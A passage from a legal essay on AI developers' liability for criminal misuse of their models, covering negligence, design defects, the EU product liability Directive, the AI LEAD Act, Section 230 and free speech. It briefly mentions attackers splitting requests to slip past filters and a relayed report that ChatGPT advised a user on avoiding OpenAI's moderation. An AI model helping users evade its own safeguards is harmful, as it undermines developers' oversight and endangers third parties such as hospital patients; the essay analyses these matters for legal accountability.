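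OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada because they raise questions of British Columbia's law and public policy (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a further motion, which became public on 7 December, it denied having a therapist's "special duty to warn". It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. According to OpenAI, her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer, more cautious versions. A few days before the motion became public, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed in their entirety. She has not ruled on duty.

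The claim that OpenAI should have called the police faces two serious difficulties. If California's approach to therapists applies, the plaintiffs may need to show that the shooter threatened an identifiable person, and descriptions of gun violence may not be enough. They must also show that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later, which is hard because the police might have detained the shooter and then released him, as they did with Poddar before he killed Tarasoff.

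The second account may give the plaintiffs a better argument because it concerns help that OpenAI itself kept providing. They would have to show that OpenAI could have recognised a banned user at reasonable cost, and that ChatGPT then contributed to the attack. ChatGPT's refusals suggest that its safeguards often worked, but a few harmful answers could outweigh many refusals. Bot Mutiny also relays a report that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

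### Whether courts can judge frontier safety

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives because it is flexible enough for general-purpose models. Product liability generally depends on a commercial product and a defect. Negligence can also cover a developer that lets someone steal its weights, uses a dangerous model carelessly inside the company, or gives a powerful model without defects to an obviously unsuitable customer. It also doesn't make a developer pay merely because its model was useful to a criminal. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that makes sending email much more efficient, which helps a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had taken sensible precautions, whereas a court applying negligence can take account of everyone else who benefits from faster email.

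Critics can fairly question whether juries can judge safety practices that experts dispute. Most of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and a precaution that was unusual when a model came out may be routine by the time of the trial. Knowing that the harm occurred may also sway jurors. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Most of those who were instead told that a flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

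That experiment should worry developers, because Hand's formula depends on the probability of harm as it looked beforehand. Jurors may also struggle to decide whether a different training method would have made a model safer, although they do decide cases about surgery and aircraft design with the help of expert witnesses. They can more easily understand that a company received a clear warning and left it unread for two weeks. Negligence is therefore better suited to judging how a developer ran its service than how it trained its model. Ramakrishnan himself does not think lawsuits are enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

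### Two versions of the hospital attack

In case A, where the attacker hides his purpose and nothing alerts the developer, the patient will probably lose because she cannot prove the developer was careless. She may persuade the court that the developer owed her a duty, since its model wrote the code. But the developer had ordinary safeguards, and much stricter ones would also have blocked the people who defend hospitals.

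Her chances would improve if other developers had taken a cheap precaution that this one had not. For example, the attacker may have split his job into small requests, and competitors may have had software that examined such requests together. Or competitors may have required users to verify their identity before asking for working attack code. The developer could argue that nothing alerted it, but that defence is weak if a careful developer would have had a safeguard that did.

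The patient's claim is much stronger in case B, where the developer's monitoring has flagged the attacker's aim but the service continues. She does not have to prove that an employee read the flag, because leaving it unread may be the careless act. Suppose only one flagged user in twenty is planning an attack, one plan in ten would succeed, and a successful attack does $40 million of harm. The expected loss is $200,000 per flag, far more than it costs to pause an account and have someone read the conversation.

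The developer will reply that the attacker would have switched to another company's model. This argument could defeat her claim if the evidence supports it, so she should look for signs that he had already tried other models and failed, or that he gave up easily when a model refused him. She must also show that the flag came early enough for the developer to withhold help that mattered. If she can do both, she should win, although the hospital probably still could not recover its purely financial losses.

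The outcome could change if the developer had closed the account promptly but told nobody, and the attacker had then used another model to complete the attack. The developer would no longer have been helping him, so the patient would have to argue that it should have warned the hospital or the police. If the attacker had named the hospital, she would have one advantage over many of the families in Tumbler Ridge, because the developer would have known whom to warn.

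## Product liability and defective design

In a product liability suit, the patient would base her claim on the model itself rather than on the conduct of the people who ran it. She would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to her injury, but not that anyone at the developer was careless. This is not necessarily easier than proving negligence, because courts weigh much the same risks and benefits when they judge a design. She would also first have to persuade a judge that a general-purpose model is a product.

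### Whether a model is a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally refuse to apply it to ideas, words and images, even when someone has acted on them violently. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product under product liability law because the alleged harm came from its ideas.

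The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead.

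Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its chatbots human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway relied partly on a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which the plaintiff alleged that a badly designed app had distracted the driver who hit them.

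The company also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualified. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed either part of the ruling.

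Conway's distinction is harder to apply to the hospital attack. A missing age check is a flaw regardless of what the chatbot writes, whereas a missing filter for attack code matters only because of the code the model produces. The developer will therefore argue that the patient is really suing over information.

Her best reply is that attack code does something when a computer runs it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it likened to a compass, and suggested that faulty software might count as a product too. Working attack code is more like the compass, while a general explanation of how such attacks work is more like the mushroom guide.

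A Florida federal court may soon have to decide how this scheme applies to ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI asked it to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The court does not appear to have ruled. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers in those cases as factual information, so the court could rule for OpenAI without deciding whether a model that writes working code is a product.

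### The test for a defective design

Many courts follow section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which requires the plaintiff to show that the model posed a foreseeable risk of harm, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided that risk, and that leaving out the alternative made the model "not reasonably safe".

To decide that last point, a court weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. An alternative does not help the plaintiff if it would have introduced dangers at least as great as the ones it removed. For example, a model that refused to discuss software flaws at all might hinder the attacker, but it would also leave hospital staff with more unfixed flaws.

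Some states make design defects easier for plaintiffs to prove. In California, a plaintiff who proves that a product's design caused her injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). That would help the patient a good deal, because the developer has records of what its filters block.

California and Florida also let a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This argument works well for a chair that collapses but is much less useful for a model, because few consumers have a clear idea of how well a model should resist a determined hacker, and California's courts allow the argument only for matters within everyday experience.

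### A safeguard as the alternative design

The obvious alternative to the model in the hospital attack is the same model with a better safeguard. Suppose the developer could have added a filter that examines a user's requests together, so that users can no longer evade the safeguards by splitting a job into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose also that the model receives 200,000 requests a year for code that exploits a software flaw, and that criminals send 200 of them. Each criminal request carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $10 million of harm, for an expected cost of $100,000.

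The filter would stop 160 of the 200 criminal requests. If half of the people it stopped succeeded with another company's model, it would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year. The filter costs $1 million a year to run, and each lawful request it wrongly refuses costs someone $500 in delay and extra work. Whether the original design was defective depends mostly on how often the filter refuses lawful requests.

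| | Precise filter | Clumsy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lawful requests refused | 2% | 10% |
| Lawful requests refused each year | About 4,000 | About 20,000 |
| Cost to lawful users | $2 million | $10 million |
| Cost of running the filter | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $8 million | $8 million |
| Net effect | $5 million gain | $3 million loss |

With these figures, the filter is worth having if it refuses fewer than about 7% of lawful requests. A model would probably be defective without the precise filter, but not without the clumsy one. Researchers can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the jury would have evidence of the refusal rate. The value of each lost answer is much harder to estimate, and a developer and a victim will choose very different figures.

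If the developer kept the attacker's conversations, an expert for the patient can send the same requests to the model with the proposed filter in place and see which ones it refuses. The expert would need to repeat the test many times because models vary in their answers. The attacker might also have reworded a refused request until it worked. Even so, the test gives the patient better evidence about a design that nobody built than most plaintiffs have, including most car crash victims.

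Precautions such as identity checks, trained refusals and automatic filters are part of the product's design, much as age checks were in *Garcia*. But a safety team's failure to read a warning is conduct, so a plaintiff should challenge it in a negligence claim.

Under Section 2(b), a court also judges the design as it was when the seller sold or distributed the product. That date is clear for a car, but a hosted model may change every few weeks, so a court would have to choose between the day the user opened an account and the day the model wrote the code. The later date makes more sense, because the developer could have improved the product until then.

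### When the misuse is a crime

A manufacturer has to allow for some misuse. People stand on chairs, and a chair that collapses under someone changing a light bulb may be defective even though its maker intended it for sitting. But courts have been much less willing to require designs that guard against criminal misuse. Special statutes also limit defect claims over guns.

A case about fertiliser comes closer to general-purpose models. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner, the Port Authority, sued companies that had made fertiliser products allegedly used in the bomb. It argued that an additive would have made the products much harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The court considered such a bombing too remote to require the makers to design against it, and stressed that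 the terrorists had transformed the products before using them.

The patient can distinguish that decision on both grounds. Criminals already use models in cyberattacks, and leading developers test for this danger before release. Her attacker also did not have to transform the model, because it wrote the code for him. The developer still has a good argument from *Arcadian* if the attacker obtained only ordinary programming help and built the attack himself.

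Foreseeability alone should not decide liability, however, because almost any crime that people commit with a computer is now a foreseeable use of a general-purpose model. It matters more whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the crime, and section 2(b) already requires the plaintiff to prove this.

### Why warnings do little against misuse

A product can also be defective if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway let that claim proceed. Such a warning can work because it reaches someone who wants to avoid the harm.

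The patient's failure-to-warn claim would fail for lack of causation. A warning would not have stopped the hospital's attacker, who knew that his code could harm patients and wanted to break in. The patient never used the model, so she would not have seen a warning, and she could not have acted on it if she had.

Warnings are more useful to deployers. If a developer knows that its model's refusals often fail in long conversations, it can tell the businesses that build on the model, and they can add their own filters. If a business omits a filter because it received no such warning, people harmed as a result would have a reasonable claim against the developer.

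### When the model is one part of a larger product

Many people use general-purpose models through a deployer's product. Section 5 of the Restatement limits the liability of companies that supply parts for other people's products. A supplier is liable if a defect in the part causes the harm. Otherwise, it is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and that integration created a defect that caused the harm.

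Under the rule, the maker of a sound valve does not have to study every machine that might contain one. Suppose a company builds a tool for testing network security on another developer's model and sells it to anyone with a credit card. If a criminal uses the tool against the hospital, the company may be at fault for accepting unidentified customers. The model's developer would not be liable for that decision unless its engineers had helped design the tool. But if the company had instructed the model to help only verified customers, and the model routinely failed to follow the instruction, the model itself might be defective.

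*Garcia* shows how much involvement may be enough at an early stage of a case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. Conway allowed the claim against Google as a component maker, contrasting it with a case in which designing seats together with the carmaker Saturn was not enough. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google strongly disagreed and denied having created, designed or managed the app.

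She also let an aiding and abetting claim against Google proceed, partly because its employees had researched the dangers of its earlier chatbot model. That part of the ruling supports some developers' worry that their own safety research may be used as evidence against them.

A base model, which other companies adapt or build upon, is a component in the ordinary sense, but whether it is defective is a harder question. The Restatement's drafters thought that a basic raw material such as sand could not be defectively designed. Because developers choose training data, train refusals and decide which abilities to offer, a developer would have a weak case for calling its model the raw material of other companies' software. An engine is a better comparison. Its maker is liable if the engine explodes, but not if a carmaker puts it in a car with bad brakes.

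A base model with few refusals is therefore not automatically defective. Selling it to experienced deployers who will add suitable filters may be reasonable, especially if the developer tells them what is missing. Selling the same model directly to the public is harder to defend. In the hospital attack, the user reaches the model through the developer's own service, so the developer supplied a finished product and is not protected by section 5.

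### The EU's new Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) directly resolves a question also raised in American law, whether software is a product. It treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or the supplier's computers, and it treats software developers as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

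Its introductory recitals exclude information, including e-books and "the mere source code of software". A European developer could use this to argue, as an American one would, that attack code is information. But the patient's complaint is better seen as being about the AI system that wrote the code, which is plainly software. Whether the code counts as information matters less if she identifies a fault in the system, such as an ineffective filter.

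Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The victim does not have to prove that a safer design existed, though a product is not defective merely because a better one is available.

Deliberate crime does not fit this definition well. One recital includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a tired worker's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Another limits reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". An attack on a hospital would not meet this test, even if it were predictable, because it is unlawful. This wording gives developers their strongest defence in Europe, although recitals do not bind courts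 as the articles do, and foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances courts must consider.

Under the Directive, if a defective product and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The Directive's example is a criminal who exploits a security flaw. But this rule applies only after the victim has proved that the product was defective, and it does not make a product defective just because a criminal used it.

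The rule could still help the patient against the maker of the hospital's software, which had a flaw that let the attacker in. If that flaw made the software less safe than the public was entitled to expect, the maker could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. The patient would probably have an easier claim against the maker than against the model's developer, because the software failed to keep the attacker out, whereas the model did what its user requested.

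#### Evidence and proof

The Directive makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence from defendants, which has often been difficult in Europe. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and may include measures to protect trade secrets. If the defendant disobeys, the court must presume that the product was defective.

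A court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must presume causation if the defect typically leads to that kind of damage. Where technical complexity, for which the recitals give machine learning as an example, makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

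These rules would help the patient find out how the developer's filters worked and whether they failed, but not how much safety against criminals the public may expect, because that is a question of legal judgement, not fact.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. If the product remains under the manufacturer's control, that includes knowledge gained after release. A developer that hosts its model therefore cannot use this defense for a jailbreak that researchers have published since release. The Directive also lets a victim sue the makers of a defective component and of the finished product together. A component maker that blames the defect on the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions must prove it, whereas the plaintiff in an American case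 under section 5 must show why the supplier is liable.

#### Who can recover, and when

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used even partly for such purposes, and pure economic loss. A European hospital therefore could not recover the cost of restoring its records or its lost income, but an injured patient could seek compensation.

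The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Models already on sale by then generally stay under the older rules, though a large enough update may count as a new product. Member states have until that date to write the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

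Germany's parliament passed the necessary law on time, in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late, and Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of 4 December, a draft had gone through public consultation but the government had not yet put a bill to parliament. The delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, its courts can only interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows.

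### The AI Liability Directive that the EU abandoned

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims by individuals or companies. It would have let victims seek evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving fault-based claims to national law.

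That law would have suited misuse by others better than the product rules do, because a victim could have focused her claim on a developer's careless response to a known danger. She would still have had to prove carelessness, and a hospital would still have needed a national law that compensated financial loss.

European politicians have reopened the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei talked to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, and quotes a Green MEP as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a good argument for making developers pay for malfunctions, but a weaker one for making them liable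 for misuse, because the product may have worked perfectly.

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American counterpart is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes it as a minimum level of protection, because it would override state law only where the two conflict.

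The bill's rule on defective designs closely follows section 2(b), including the need for a reasonable alternative design, but a plaintiff would not have to prove one if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A separate provision would make developers strictly liable for a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition when someone uses or misuses it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Unlike the EU recital, this provision does not limit foreseeable behaviour to lawful behaviour, so the patient would have a stronger argument under the bill than under the Directive. The provision also does not expressly require an alternative design, so plaintiffs would surely try to use it to avoid proving one.

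A hospital that is a company may be unable to sue under the bill, because the section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. Yet the bill also treats financial injury as harm, defines a person to include companies, and refers in its headings to harm to a "business or consumer". Congress would need to fix this inconsistency if it wants businesses to recover.

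If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each would be liable for the portion its own conduct caused. The bill defines deployers broadly enough to include someone who uses a model for personal purposes, so the person who attacked the hospital might qualify. The developer could then argue that the attacker caused most of the damage. An anonymous attacker is unlikely to pay his share, so the patient might prove her case and still recover only a fraction of her loss.

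According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs would have four years to sue, and the Act would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which raises questions of fairness. The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* showed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

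### The patient and the hospital in cases A and B

In case A, the attacker conceals his purpose and nothing alerts the developer. The patient's best argument is that the model lacked a filter that could recognise the attack from a series of innocent-looking requests. She could win in the United States if such a filter was feasible, would probably have stopped this attacker and would have refused few lawful requests. If the only effective alternative was to stop the model from writing such code for anyone, she should lose. The developer's ordinary safeguards do not automatically protect it from liability, but they narrow the gap between its design and the alternative.

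Not having to prove carelessness helps her little in case A, because evidence that a better filter was practical would usually also show that a careful developer would have used it. Her position improves more in a state like California, where the developer may have to justify its design.

In case B, the developer's monitoring correctly flags the attacker's aim, but the service continues. If an employee ignored the flag, the patient's claim is for negligence. The patient has a design claim only if the product itself should have responded, for example by pausing the account until someone had checked it. If one flagged user in twenty is planning an attack, that design would interrupt nineteen lawful users for each attacker. This would be easy to justify if the pause lasted an hour, but not if it lasted several weeks.

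The hospital has a weaker claim than the patient in both cases, because American product liability law, like negligence law, usually excludes purely financial loss. The hospital could try to describe its corrupted records as damaged property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. It might do better with a contract claim against the supplier of its records software, if the contract allows one, but that would not give the model's developer a reason to improve its safeguards.

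## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

Even if the patient has a good claim in negligence or product liability, the developer can raise two defences that do not depend on how careful it was. Either can lead a judge to dismiss the case before anyone examines the developer's safeguards. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute from 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, because a court order to pay damages is an act of government.

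### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* gives the example of a defamatory Facebook post, for which the writer is responsible and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. The statute does not cover intellectual property claims, so it did not protect Cox or Midjourney.

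To claim immunity under Section 230, a defendant must show that it runs or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that someone else provided that information (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*). The last condition is the hardest for AI developers to meet. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helped to create it can lose protection even if a user did most of the work.

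Many courts decide whether a service is immune by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a defamatory post would not count, because it doesn't make the post any more defamatory. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, denied the site immunity for those questions because they allegedly led to illegal discrimination, but granted it immunity for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

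### Who creates a chatbot's answer

The main argument for treating a model's answer as the developer's own content is that the model writes the harmful part, even though the user supplies the aim. An attacker who asks for code to break into a hospital's computers may type two sentences and receive 200 lines of new code. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output, according to Brown. OpenAI's Sam Altman apparently agreed too. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", the news site Semafor reports.

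A developer can argue that a chatbot writes nothing until someone prompts it, and that it learned to write from text by other people. When people used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, a Musk supporter compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad" (Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*).

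The comparison is poor because a pen supplies none of the words. The argument about other people's text is better, but only for some answers. If a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, the page's author still provided the information. The same isn't true of a newly written answer, even if every fact in it came from somewhere else. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, a company accused of selling files on people. The court treated LiveRamp as a provider of the files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

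### The scam advertisements on Facebook

Two rulings from 24 March 2026 show where one judge set the limits of these defences. Both cases were about Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Scammers used the advertisements to persuade people to buy the shares, which pushed up the price, and then sold their own.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, scam victims alleged that Meta's advertising software had used generative AI to write some of the false text in the advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. He accepted that the software would not have produced the text "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by scammers. Seeborg dismissed that case under Section 230 because Meta's tools were content-neutral.

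*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) says *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover new material a model generates. That reading would defeat the prompt argument in most misuse cases. Seeborg is also hearing the federal suit by the estate of the man who killed his mother after using ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have to argue the point before him.

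*Bouck* is still weak authority. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that Seeborg was assuming the victims' allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case on other grounds. He reasoned that if Meta had made the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the victims from bringing it under state law. That statute would not bar a suit by a patient injured in a cyberattack.

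Other courts have moved in the same direction. A 2024 ruling in *Forrest v. Meta* let a very similar claim proceed, and Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts are increasingly reluctant to dismiss cases under Section 230 when AI tools allegedly contributed to the unlawful content. Judges have also started to apply the ordinary rules of defamation to chatbots' false statements. OpenAI won such a case in Georgia in 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports.

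No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. The plaintiffs in one suit over the Florida State University shooting expect OpenAI to rely on Section 230 (Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). Under current rulings, OpenAI would probably lose that argument, except perhaps for answers that merely repeated a public source.

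The defence has also become less valuable to companies that expect it to succeed eventually. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence, so it may first have to go through evidence-gathering and a trial. Deeplinks' *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, warns that small services can't afford this as easily as Meta can. The highest court in Massachusetts does allow an immediate appeal, according to its opinion in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), but Meta lost that appeal.

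### The mushroom guide

First Amendment protection does not depend on who created the content, so a developer whose Section 230 defence fails can still rely on the First Amendment. The most helpful precedent for developers is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the case about the two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants. The court held that the book's contents were not a product. It also rejected the hunters' negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate, and said that free speech values would have discouraged the court from creating such a duty.

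The judges accepted that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip", and feared that authors would keep useful knowledge to themselves if they had to pay for every injury that followed from it. The plaintiffs suggested limiting liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but the court saw no clear way to separate such books from other advice.

A developer can make the same argument about a model that answers questions on medicine, chemistry and network security. But Putnam bought finished copies of the guide from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. A developer trains the model that writes the answers, tests it and decides what it should refuse, so the developer is much more involved in the content than Putnam was. *Winter* also concerned mistakes, whereas the attack code in the hospital case worked exactly as the user wanted and injured someone who had never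 chosen to rely on it.

### The murder manual

In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to murder Horn's ex-wife, Mildred, and his disabled eight-year-old son, Trevor. Horn stood to receive about $2 million that the boy had won in a settlement. Perry killed both of them and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. He had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a 130-page guide to contract killing. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting Perry.

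To get a ruling on free speech alone, Paladin conceded that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it knew and intended that they would use the book to plan murders, and that the book had helped Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, holding that the book did not meet the Supreme Court's incitement test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969).

In *Brandenburg*, the Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Under this test, a state can punish a man who urges an angry crowd to smash a hospital's doors, but not someone who writes online that hospitals deserve to be hacked. If *Brandenburg* governed everything a chatbot writes, developers would almost never be liable, since a user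 may take weeks to carry out a crime and the model may never have urged him to do it.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, reversed the trial judge's decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997). Judge Luttig explained that *Brandenburg* protects arguments for breaking the law, whereas *Hit Man* taught people how to break it. Earlier courts had drawn the same distinction in tax cases. A speaker may tell an audience that income tax is unconstitutional, but may not help its members fill in false returns. Luttig also cited *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which the court found that a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets was "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep its protection.

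*Mendelsohn* is a useful precedent for the patient because working attack code does even more of the criminal's work than a betting program does. A later case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), also supports her. A federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

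### Why *Rice* leads back to intent

Luttig wrote that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse the information. Without that protection, people who publish to a large and varied audience might stop sharing lawful and useful material. Luttig therefore did not hold that everyone who gives detailed help to a criminal is liable. He did not need to decide how far the protection went, because Paladin had conceded intent. Paladin later said it had meant only that criminal use was foreseeable, but the court held it to its original words.

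The court also found enough evidence of intent apart from the concession. The book described itself as an instruction manual for murder and encouraged its readers to kill. Paladin's catalogue promised to teach them how to avoid being caught, and a jury could take its disclaimer, "For academic study only!", as a joke. A jury could also find that the book's only genuine use was to help murderers.

Almost none of this applies to an ordinary general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses and whose developer usually forbids criminal ones. On the evidence that mattered in *Rice*, the developer most like Paladin is the one in case C, which advertises to people who want to break into systems. *Rice* therefore gives much the same result as *Grokster*. A developer that wants to help criminals cannot use the First Amendment as a defence, but one that merely foresees misuse can argue that the First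 Amendment protects it.

That argument is weaker for a hosted model than for a book. A developer can refuse one user's request without refusing anyone else's, whereas Paladin sent every reader the same text, and a publisher of lawful books cannot know which buyer is dangerous. Luttig's worry about large audiences has little force when a user has named his target, because the developer is then more like an adviser who helps one client with a false tax return than like a publisher.

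### Whether a model's answer is speech

All of this holds only if a chatbot's answer is speech. The judge in *Garcia* declined to decide that at an early stage, and the question remains open. Developers make some choices that resemble an editor's, such as which topics a model should avoid and what tone it should take. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, though it did not rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. But nobody at a developer chooses the specific sentences a model gives a user, and it is odd to call a message someone's speech when no person meant it.

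Users have a better claim to free-speech protection than the developer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' right to receive it, whatever rights the foreign senders had. A novelist who asks a chatbot about poisons has a similar interest in the answer, whether or not the chatbot itself has speech rights.

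A developer that claims its model's answers as its own speech also weakens its defence under Section 230, which covers only information provided by someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and so fell outside Section 230. A developer can avoid this contradiction by relying on its users' free speech rights instead.

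If a model's answers are speech, a law that makes developers liable for answering questions on a listed subject would be hard to defend in court. Courts usually strike down laws that single out speech for its content unless the state can show that the law serves a compelling need and is narrowly written to meet it. A rule against explaining software flaws, for instance, would also block answers to the people who repair them.

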